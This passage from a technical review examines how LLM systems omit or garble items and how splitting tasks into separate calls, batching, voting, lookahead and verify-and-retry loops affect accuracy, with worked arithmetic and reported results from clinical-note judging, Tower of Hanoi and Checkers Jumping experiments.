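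In practice a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no judge told to check completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact checking, flag if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact-by-fact checking, flag if a critical or less important fact is missing | 59.0% | 35.7% |
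| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of both kinds, much as separate checks did on HaluEval. Voting, rewording the prompt and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make a judge usable either.

The judge detected omissions better when the researchers split the task into steps. One model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then decided whether the note contained each of the roughly 38 facts. On a smaller set of notes, the judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly with one open question, 63% when it also had the list of facts, and 79% when it had to give a verdict on every fact. Most of the gain came from requiring a verdict on each fact. A large reasoning budget alone raised the figure only to 67%.

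The verdicts still need a rule for combining them. Averaging them hides a single omission, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Flagging a note whenever any fact is missing is too strict, because a good note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation. A simple version of this rule, with about 62 facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of clean notes. Restricting the rule to critical facts reduced false alarms to 2.7%, but the method then missed three quarters of the omissions.

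The single prompt in the last row caught more omissions and cost 4.6 cents per note. Fact-by-fact checking cost about ten times as much, or three times as much if several notes shared one list of facts. However, it identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, while the single prompt returns only a score. Both methods almost always failed when the note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one mention. These cases are arguably only partial omissions, since a careful reader could still find the fact.

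Fact-by-fact checking resembles the way the researchers built their test, which may favour it. A doctor reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact judge and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the fact-by-fact judge every time. But the doctor is one of the researchers, and their company runs a judge of this kind in production. The ordinary judges ran without reasoning and could give only short answers. A Gemini judge did better under similar prompts, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean ones. The single prompt flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. This threshold didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes, because 44% of the commercial notes without a confirmed error also scored below 10.

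Unlike the models, doctors don't seem to miss omissions more often than other errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of other errors.

### Omissions in systems that people use

According to Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes. A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of these, 31.3% had at least one confirmed error, and at least 87 notes had a confirmed omission. The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

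The study probably undercounts omissions. Its verification panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Many of the rejected cases may have been harmless, but an omission is also harder to confirm because there is no text to point to.

Omissions also make up a large share of the discrepancies in doctors' notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, which is within the range found in audits of AI notes. Any note leaves things out, and a scribe may leave out a fact as unimportant or never process it at all. The note looks the same either way, so these counts give an upper limit on the number of inputs the scribe never processed.

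Answer keys for school tests leave less room for judgement, because a fill-in-the-blank question needs a list of every acceptable answer. Chen and colleagues ran a system that used ten models to write such questions, producing 43,227 scored items. Among 2,586 failed items, an automatic grader attributed 316 failures to a missing valid answer and 33 to a wrong answer in the key. A model also criticised each draft key. With each round of criticism, the keys contained fewer wrong answers but omitted more valid ones, as expected from the WordNet experiment.

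The ten-to-one ratio is a rough indication at best, because the grader gave the same verdict only 25% of the time when the researchers reran it on the failed items. They treat the figures as evidence of the direction of the errors and have released the materials for a blind check by human raters.

Experts can spot omissions that other readers would miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge a question-answering system's answers about the scientists' own papers. From 68 questions and answers, they drew up a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories. One question asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before use. The system described a test in which 8 of the 185 microphones had problems. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which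 had led to most of the engineers' later improvements.

A model developer who read the same answer also noticed that it left out something crucial, but only the expert saw that it put the tests in the wrong order. When ten other scientists tried the list of error patterns, it helped them find invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked, but they didn't need it to notice incomplete answers.

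## Experiments that split the task into separate calls

Checking a summary one sentence at a time raised GPT-4's recall in 2024, mostly because the model flagged more summaries. Arithmetic is a cleaner test of whether separate calls help, because a model can't get a multiplication right just by flagging more readily.

### Divide, solve, merge

Zhang and colleagues write the procedure as a short program that calls a language model with three fixed prompts. The program first uses a dividing prompt to have the model cut the input into parts. It then sends each part with a solving prompt in a separate call, which doesn't include the other parts or their answers. Finally, it joins the answers and sends them with a merging prompt to get the result of the whole task.

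This single-level version can leave parts that are still too large to solve reliably. In the recursive version, the user sets a size limit, and the program runs the whole procedure again on any part above it.

For long multiplication, the dividing prompt asks the model to split a string of digits as near the middle as possible. The solving prompt asks for one product and nothing else, and the merging prompt spells out the place values. On 4738 × 6295, the single-level version works like this:

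1. Two calls split 4738 into 47 and 38, and 6295 into 62 and 95. The program forms the four pairs.
2. Four calls return 2,914, 4,465, 2,356 and 3,610.
3. One call computes 2,914 × 10,000 + 4,465 × 100 = 29,586,500 and 2,356 × 100 + 3,610 = 239,210, then adds them to get 29,825,710.

That makes seven calls. With a size limit of one digit, the recursive version needs 31 calls: 10 to split numbers, 16 to multiply single digits and 5 to merge.

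| Stage | Errors it makes less likely | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | Skipping 47 × 95 or doing 38 × 62 twice, because the program makes one call per pair | A bad split, which spoils every product that uses the part |
| Solve | Slipping from one product into another, because each call contains only one | Missing context, if a part makes sense only beside another |
| Merge | Misplaced zeros, because the prompt states the place values | Dropping, miscopying or wrongly adding a result |

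Splitting doesn't stop a model from giving 47 × 95 as 4,365 instead of 4,465. It can also make a small error more damaging. If the dividing call splits 6295 into 62 and 59, two of the four products are wrong and the total is 29,655,142. This is exactly 4738 × 6259, so the later steps are correct for the numbers they received and don't reveal the error. The merging call can also omit a product, such as 2,356, which gives 29,590,110, the same total as if the model had never multiplied 38 by 62.

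### Why multiplication gained and addition didn't

Zhang and colleagues tested the recursive version on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scoring answers by edit distance. They compared it with a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a vote over several reasoned answers, and two methods that solve sub-tasks one after another. For multiplication, the recursive version scored better than all of them with both models. For addition, neither splitting nor step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than a direct answer. Edit distance counts wrong digits, so a method can score best even if most of its products are wrong.

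The results fit Zhang and colleagues' rule for when splitting helps. The task must have many parallel sub-tasks and be too hard for a transformer to answer directly. By their analysis, a transformer can answer addition problems directly. Division and planning don't meet the first condition because their steps depend on one another.

The merging step may be a simpler explanation. To split 4738 + 6295, a model adds 47 + 62 = 109 and 38 + 95 = 133, then merges them as 10,900 + 133 = 11,033. The merge is another addition, nearly as long as the original, so splitting saves little work. Merging the parts of a product also takes only addition, but that is much easier for a model than multiplying long numbers.

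### Pauli strings in two and three parts

Hou and colleagues derived their prediction for splitting from the accuracy cliff. If a model divides a task of N steps into k equal parts, their law becomes

accuracy = θ × exp(−b N a^(N/k − 1))

where b is still the basic error rate, a is its growth factor, and θ is the share of accuracy that survives dividing and merging. Each part is short, so the error rate has less room to grow. With the earlier values of b = 0.001, a = 1.03 and N = 100, and no losses from merging, the predicted accuracy is as follows.

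| Parts | Steps per part | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 65.3% |
| 4 | 25 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 87.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 90.5% |

Most of the gain comes from splitting the task in half. Splitting it into more parts cannot raise accuracy above 90.5%, because the model still has a basic error rate of 0.1% on each of the 100 steps. If a were 1, accuracy would be 90.5% in every row and splitting would make no difference.

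The formula also implies that short tasks aren't worth splitting. With 20 steps, one call is right 96.6% of the time and two half-length calls 97.4%, so a merge that fails 1% of the time would cancel the gain. With 100 steps, the merge could fail almost three quarters of the time and splitting would still be more accurate than one call.

Hou and colleagues tested this on Pauli strings, with the models dividing the task, solving the parts and merging the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy falls to 50% rose from about 80 positions without splitting to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. They read these lengths directly from the data; the fitted curve had given 89 for the unsplit task. When they ignored the phase, the 50% length rose from 94 to beyond 160, the longest length they measured.

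In their approximation, the 50% length grows in proportion to the number of parts. The measured gains are smaller, and the third part added far less than the second. The full formula also gives less than proportional growth. In the example above, two parts raise the 50% length from 76 steps to about 120.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors both in dividing the strings and in merging the partial products. It divided the strings faithfully in 98% of cases with two parts but only 76% with three. When all its partial products were right, it still merged them wrongly 18% of the time with two parts and 24% with three. With the phase included, Flash never reached a stretch of high accuracy when it split the task, even on short strings. When the researchers ignored the phase, the merging losses disappeared and the 50% length rose from 39 to 71 and then 77. So Flash could join the operators but often failed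 to multiply two or three phases together, which a line of code could do perfectly. Pro divided the strings faithfully 99% of the time and merged correct parts wrongly at most 0.5% of the time.

The formula roughly predicted accuracy in the solving stage. Pro got all the parts right 3% to 6% more often than its single-call curve implied, and Flash got them all right 25% to 31% less often.

These results weaken Zhang and colleagues' condition that the task must be too hard to answer directly. Finding each operator requires only a lookup in a small multiplication table, and no position depends on any other, so a transformer can almost certainly do this part of the task directly. Splitting still raised the 50% length a great deal, which suggests that a model can lose its place in a long task even when the task is easy in theory.

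### Making a complete list before solving

Separate calls prevent omissions only if the list of sub-tasks is complete. In multiplication, the two numbers determine the list, but when the items are in a document, the model has to find them first.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, designed a method for this situation called EVE (extraction, validation and enumeration). They tested it on a kind of safety analysis in which the model reads a description of a machine, must find every sensor, controller and actuator (a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor), and then lists the unsafe actions that could result from them. The descriptions came from 100 patents, and the models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max.

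In the extraction stage, the program sends up to four differently worded prompts for the full list and keeps every item that appears in any response. In the validation stage, it sends up to four more prompts to check whether each item belongs on the list and follows the majority answer.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One extraction prompt | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two extraction prompts | 87.8% | 33.1% |
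| Three extraction prompts | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| Four extraction prompts | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four extraction and four validation prompts | 81.4% | 73.8% |

A single request for a list missed a third of the items. If each prompt missed items independently, two prompts would find 88.1% of them and four would find 98.6%. Measured recall matched this prediction with two prompts but fell below it with more, so some items are probably hard to find however the question is worded.

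Validation removed most of the false items but also about one in nine of the real ones that extraction had found. The final list still lacked nearly a fifth of the components, and about a quarter of its entries were wrong. Chen and Fleming report gains of 24% in recall and 29% in precision over a single prompt. These are relative gains, equal to about 16 percentage points each. One row of their results looks mistaken, because the scores for four extraction prompts without validation are identical to those for one extraction prompt.

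They attribute most of the remaining errors to aliases. A patent may call the same part "front radar" in one place and "obstacle detection sensor" in another, and a model that doesn't recognize the match lists it twice. The duplicates then produce repeated sub-tasks, much like adding 38 × 62 a second time.

In the enumeration stage, a program loops over every combination of components and types of unsafe action, and a model then describes each one. For a machine with three sensors, two controllers, two actuators and four types of unsafe action, the loop produces 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 cases. When the researchers asked a model for all the cases in one answer, it gave an average of 4 per patent, compared with 111 using the loop.

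The loop can't skip a combination, but it multiplies any mistake in the list. In this example, one missed sensor removes 16 cases and one invented sensor adds 16. The 111 therefore includes all cases, whether or not they are correct. Qwen VL-Max had 220 cases per patent, while the other models had about 80 each, and duplicate components could explain part of that difference.

### Letting the model write the plan

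Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate set of prompts for each task. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues had the model list the sub-tasks itself for any problem, including ones whose steps depend on each other.

The model labels each sub-task and can use that label in another sub-task to refer to the result. In one example, the problem is to replace each word in "Lucy, Abdou, Olivier" with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model writes two sub-tasks: P-1, which replaces the words, and P-2, which reads "Reverse the list: {P-1}". The program solves P-1 first, puts its answer, [5, 6, 8], into P-2 and gets [8, 6, 5]. A merging call then returns [8, 6]. If a sub-task is still too large, the model keeps dividing it until it replies that what remains is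 a unit problem.

The researchers tested splitting the task into separate calls on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, with 100 problems of each size. They compared splitting with step-by-step methods that sampled several answers and picked the most consistent one, so that both approaches used similar amounts of computation. Splitting performed better only on problems above a certain size.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Splitting starts to win between |
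|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | Same task | 20 and 50 words |
| Join one letter from each word | Other tasks | 10 and 20 words |
| Replace words with their lengths, then reverse | Other tasks | 5 and 7 words |

Below these sizes, the extra dividing and merging steps reduced accuracy more than the shorter parts improved it, which is consistent with Hou and colleagues' formula. Above these sizes, splitting was also faster because the model wrote fewer tokens in total.

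When the model writes the plan, a sub-task can end up without its input. If the model doesn't follow the syntax for labels, the program can't fill in the result, and the sub-task becomes "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The merging prompt therefore tells the model that it may fix mistakes in the partial answers. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the model then usually ignores the partial answers and solves the original problem directly. This recovers the answer on short problems, but on long ones the model is again working through the whole problem in one call, which splitting was meant to avoid.

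### Dividing with a program, with a model or not at all

When the items have clear boundaries, such as digits, lines or rows of a table, a program can divide the input without error and make exactly one call per item. Splitting the input takes a model when the boundaries depend on meaning, for example when one sentence contains three claims or a patent names a part in passing. Even then, a program can often check the split. If the parts should be exact pieces of the input, the program can join them and compare the result with the original. This check would have caught Flash's unfaithful splits.

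Telling a model to work in groups within a single answer does not adequately replace separate calls. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (*Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, 2026) gave 15 models 2,000 short items, split 55 to 45 between two labels, and asked which label was more common. They used only items that two test models had labelled correctly one at a time. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst ordering of the same items, and it was usually highest when the majority came first. The researchers also tried a prompt on three models that suggested handling the items in groups and adding up the counts, but it brought no consistent gain.

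The models' written reasoning suggests why. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 72% mainly covered consecutive items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. A model told to work in groups can easily stop before it reaches the second group, but a loop in a program can't stop early in this way, whatever the model does.

If every step of a task is mechanical, a program can do the whole task, so there is no need to split it. A model asked for 4738 × 6295 can write that expression in Python and run it. In the *AI-rithmetic* tests of long addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the usual drop in accuracy when it ran code. Hou and colleagues disabled tools because they were testing the models themselves. For a user who only needs the product of two Pauli strings, a few lines of code are a better solution than splitting the task into two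 or three calls.

If a model writes code for the task but has to retype 2,000 numbers into its program, it may drop some, because copying a long list is itself a repetitive task. This problem disappears if the program reads the numbers from a file.

When a task needs judgement, as in checking a report, a program can still do the rest. The table below shows a sensible way to divide the work between program and model, based on the errors in these experiments.

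| Task | Divide | Solve | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication, Pauli strings | Program | Program | Program |
| Counting positive reviews among 2,000 | Program | Model | Program |
| Checking each sentence of a report | Program, or a model if sentences contain several claims | Model | Program |
| Safety analysis of a machine | Model finds the parts, program combines them | Model | Program |

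No study discussed here compares splits made by a program with splits made by a model on the same task, or compares either with code. The argument for this division is based on the models' failures, such as Flash's merging errors and the short lists that models wrote without EVE's loop.

### Many questions in one prompt

In some experiments, accuracy instead improved when questions shared a call. Batch prompting puts several unrelated questions into one call, originally to save money. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, using 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks. As the number of questions per prompt rose from 1 to 15, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, and the reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710.

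They attribute the gain to less overthinking. Asked to join the last letters of "Oswaldo José Luis Sheldon Tara", DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer, "oésna", within a few hundred tokens. It then wrote over 5,000 more tokens about capital letters and the accent on the é, until the request timed out without an answer, which counted as wrong. When the same question was asked together with similar ones, the model answered them all briefly. Telling the models to think less worked worse than grouping questions. When the prompt told o1 to use at most 100 reasoning tokens, its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle fell from 96% to 45%, and it still wrote nearly 2,000 tokens.

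The saving in tokens is large and appears on every benchmark, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. With 100 questions per benchmark, a difference of three or four points could be due to chance. On the SciTab question set, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 71% to 97%, which accounts for more than a third of its average gain, while o1's rose from 70% to 71%.

Even so, batching clearly did these models little harm, whereas a single stream of 100 letters or sums clearly does harm them. One difference is the number of items. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on between 2 and 2,000 easy items and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive reviews. The models could handle every item correctly on its own. Their success rate fell slightly at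 around 20 to 100 items and collapsed at higher counts. With 1,000 items, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues stopped at 15 questions, below the range where the decline began.

Batch prompting is also scored differently, with credit given for each question separately and no need to combine the answers. A model that gets 78.2% of questions right would get all 15 in a prompt right only about 2.5% of the time if its errors were independent. On a long product or a count of reviews, one error is enough to make the result wrong.

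In a variant of the counting experiment, models had to write a label for every item before giving the total. They left out the later items in only 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly always with 500 items or more. But they also miscounted the labels, sometimes when every label was right. A program that counted the labels would have removed those errors without splitting the task into separate calls.

The kind of sub-task matters too. A reasoning model can spend thousands of unnecessary tokens on a hard question, and putting several questions in the same call may prevent this. Replacing B with C leaves little to overthink, so the main risk is that the model loses its place among near-identical steps. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the last-letter example shows that a reasoning model can overthink an easy task as well. Someone who splits a report into 100 separate checks might therefore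 want a low reasoning setting for each call.

*Batch-of-Thought* (2026) has a model review its answers to several questions together, and its results suggest that the best group size depends on the task. Spam detection is a uniform task where comparing items helps, and accuracy peaked at 16 messages per group. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy peaked at two to four questions per group and then slowly declined. With eight or more questions, answers were on average 30% shorter than with four, so each question probably got too little reasoning.

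Length in tokens seems to be a poor guide to group size. In the counting study, padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the length of the input but hardly changed success rates. The number of items had a much stronger effect. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' argument that separate calls help by shortening the text before each new token, although padding is easier to ignore than a model's own earlier answers.

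For a long uniform task, moderate groups may work better than one call for the whole task or one call per step. In the example with 100 steps, ten calls of ten steps give 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for 100 calls of one step. If merging 100 results instead of ten loses an extra 3% of correct answers, single-step calls lose their advantage. They help mainly when the program also checks or repeats each one.

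## Experiments with retries, voting and looking ahead

In a dependent task such as the Tower of Hanoi, a program can't work out the moves in parallel, because each one starts from the position the previous move left. It can instead make one model call per move and pass the new position to the next call. Each call then gives the model little text to lose track of, but one wrong move affects every move after it. Because each step is short, the program can repeat or check it with little computation before going on to the next.

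### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the program put that position into the next prompt.

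The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. Two replies counted as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position matched exactly. Suppose one call is right with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong calls agree with each other. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

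This is the gambler's ruin formula, which gives the chance that a given player in a two-player game is the first to lead by k points. With p = 0.99, it gives the following results.

| Lead k | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Average calls per move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
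| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 98.9% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99 and adds about one call. For a task of s steps and a target success rate t, the required lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up. With p = 0.99 and t = 0.95, this gives 3.66 for the million-move puzzle, so k = 4. Because k grows with the logarithm of s, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln(s).

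About one in a thousand short replies from gpt-4.1-mini was wrong, so a lead of 3 votes was enough. The run needed at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round had 256 tokens, so the total output was probably above 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring the error rates and costs of several models on a sample of moves. They estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

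They also argue that each call should do only one step. If a call does many steps, two replies match only when every step matches, which is rare for long replies. With p = 0.99 and a 95% target, their cost formula implies that using calls of 10 steps costs about 10% more than using single-step calls, calls of 100 steps twice as much, and calls of 1,000 steps about 17,000 times as much. But the formula uses the same price per step however many steps share a prompt. In practice a ten-step call includes the instructions once instead of ten times, so calls of a few steps could well be cheaper than single-step calls.

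### Throwing out suspicious replies

Before the vote, MAKER also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The error rate rose to around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, because a model that had made an early mistake tended to contradict itself at length. In one reply, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

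Overlong replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. Removing them still mattered because certain moves produced them repeatedly. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. Without red-flagging, both were wrong much more often, especially when a lenient program tried to repair badly formatted replies.

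MAKER's format check also tested directly for missing inputs. It rejected any position that didn't contain each of the disks 1 to 20 exactly once, so a model that forgot a disk while copying the position lost its vote.

The hardest move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. One peg held a long stack, written from bottom to top as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Some replies misread the first number in the list as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto "14". The replies with this wrong move fell into two groups, one with 13 at the start of the list and the other with 13 at the end. Votes had to match on the resulting position as well as the move, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, which helped the right one pull ahead.

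*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, says that MAKER executes a known plan and that planning is the next step. The result also comes from a single run, so it doesn't rule out that MAKER would fail half the time.

In a first attempt to remove the need for a plan, Meyerson and colleagues tested long multiplication. Some calls proposed ways to split the problem, and others voted on the proposals. Further calls solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. As k rose, gpt-4.1-mini reached 100% accuracy on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. The voters judged candidate answers instead of producing matching ones, so the formula above doesn't strictly apply.

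### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Under the voting formula, voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting to a lead of 3 reduces its accuracy to 23%, and a lead of 10 reduces it to under 2%.

Majority voting can also lower accuracy outside puzzles. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it did so on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond science questions for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Voting across different models doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

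*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for milder cases. If the errors of N votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes counts as more than 3.3. Giving each voter a different strategy didn't solve the problem in the mathematics competition the paper studied.

Long tasks leave very little room for errors shared between votes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a share ρ of single-call failures as hitting every vote at once, so the error rate after voting can't fall below ρ times the error rate of one call. For a 95% chance of completing a million moves, voting can get at most about one move in 20 million wrong. If single calls err once in a thousand, ρ would have to be below about 1 in 20,000. Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors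 were independent by running the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, and found no move that was wrong both times. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a few moves in a million where errors repeat, and the full run did contain some.

### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case for voting because no move is very hard. But Checkers Jumping has a few moves that a model gets wrong more than half the time, as Pushkin and Abbé found in the experiments described earlier. They had each call handle one move and voted on each move until one answer led by 3 votes, as in MAKER but without red-flagging. They compared this with their own method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD). The table gives the share of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle.

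| Model | Pieces a side | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 pieces a side but never with 15 or 17. The result depends on whether the puzzle contains a position that the model consistently gets wrong, not on length alone.

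The models mostly chose the right move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. When a red piece joined a long run of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, so its board was one square short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece to a long blue run. The first error drops an input and the second repeats one, both in runs of identical symbols, which also cause trouble in copying tests. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the squares but haven't tested it.

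They doubt that red-flagging would catch errors that a model makes consistently and with confidence. A simple count would catch the errors they print, though. A board with 13 pieces a side always has 27 squares, so one line of code could reject a board with 26 or 28, much as MAKER's format check rejects a position with a missing disk. Voting with that check might do far better than 0%, but nobody has reported the experiment. Better still, a program could apply the chosen move to the board, so the model would only have to choose the move, which it does well.

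### How looking ahead repairs a hard step

LEAD uses little compute on easy moves and much more on hard ones. For each move, it first samples as many independent answers as there are pieces on a side, so 13 in a 13-piece puzzle. If they all agree, it accepts the move.

If they don't, the program asks the model for rollouts, which are sequences of the next eight moves and positions. Half of the rollouts start from the current position and half start one move earlier. The first move of a rollout from the earlier position overlaps with the move the program has already accepted. If the two moves differ, the program discards the rollout and asks again. It then counts each rollout's answer for the current move as a vote until one answer leads by 3.

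A model that writes several moves ahead may notice that a wrong board makes a later move impossible, then go back and correct the board within the same reply. On easy moves, however, looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate. Qwen3-235B solved the 14-piece puzzle in every run with plain voting but in only 84% of runs with LEAD.

Starting earlier helps because a model may get a move wrong when it is the first step of a reply but right when it is the second or third, as with GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 pieces a side.

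| Where the rollout starts | Hardest move correct |
|---|---|
| At the hardest move | 50% |
| One move earlier | 74% |
| Two moves earlier | 100% |

In rollouts that started one move earlier, the first move was also right 74% of the time, and accuracy stayed at about that level afterward. So the rollouts that got the first move right seem to have got the later moves right too, including the hardest one. If so, discarding rollouts with a wrong first move raises accuracy on the hardest move from 74% to nearly 100%.

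That is enough to win the vote, because each round adds one vote from the current position, which is right half the time, and one from the earlier position, which is nearly always right. The right answer therefore gains two votes or the two votes cancel out, so the wrong answer almost never takes the lead. With votes from the current position alone, the right answer would win only half the time, however many votes the program collected.

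A reply that begins with a correct move tends to stay correct, which Pushkin and Abbé call positive conditioning. It is the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. Positive conditioning was weaker in o4-mini.

They also removed the parts of LEAD one at a time. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini's success fell from 76% to 28% when rollouts stopped at the current move, to 52% when the program kept rollouts that contradicted earlier moves, and to 0% when all rollouts started at the current position. The overlap between rollouts from different starting positions is therefore essential. The benefit of discarding inconsistent rollouts is less certain, because with 12 pieces a side, o4-mini succeeded slightly more often without this step (64% against 56%).

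LEAD still fails if all the first answers agree on the same mistake. If a model gets a move wrong in the same way 95% of the time, 17 answers will all be wrong 42% of the time, and the program won't look ahead. This became a problem for GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces and Qwen3-235B with 16, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70, drawn from a fixed pool of 70 replies. In the example, 70 answers would all be wrong only about 3% of the time. Because they made the change after seeing where the models failed, these two results are weaker evidence than the rest.

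With o4-mini, the method used about 7 million tokens on a 13-piece puzzle that takes 195 moves, or roughly 36,000 tokens per move. Voting used 1.5 million tokens on the same puzzle, and making one call per move used 0.46 million.

### Retrying until a check passes

A program that can check a step doesn't need a vote. It can ask the model for one candidate at a time and keep the first that passes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop with a limit of R tries per step. If every try at a step fails, the program abandons the task.

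Extra tries make it more likely that some candidate passes the check, but they don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the check passes 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Each try then has a 54% chance of producing a right candidate that passes and a 4% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. An accepted candidate is wrong 0.04/0.58 = 6.9% of the time, whether it passed on the first try or the fifth.

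Lowering the error rate requires a better model, a stricter check or another way of choosing, such as voting among accepted candidates. If voting continues until one answer leads by 3 votes, the 6.9% error rate falls to about 1 in 2,500, provided the errors are independent. MAKER similarly removes flagged replies before the vote.

For a whole task of N steps, let r be the highest chance that the check rejects a candidate, and e the highest chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. Both apply to steps that start from a correct state. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of completing the task with every accepted step correct is at least

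[(1 − rᴿ)(1 − e)]ᴺ

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the R tries passes, and the second is the chance that the accepted result is right. The formula is the compounding law with the product of these two factors as the step accuracy.

Their example has 100 steps, up to 12 tries per step, and hypothetical probabilities r = 0.5 and e = 0.0002. The chance that all 12 tries fail is 0.5¹² = 0.000244, and the bound is (0.999756 × 0.9998)¹⁰⁰, a little above 0.956. The limit is 1,200 attempts, but when half of the candidates pass, a step takes fewer than two attempts on average, so the whole task takes fewer than 200 on average.

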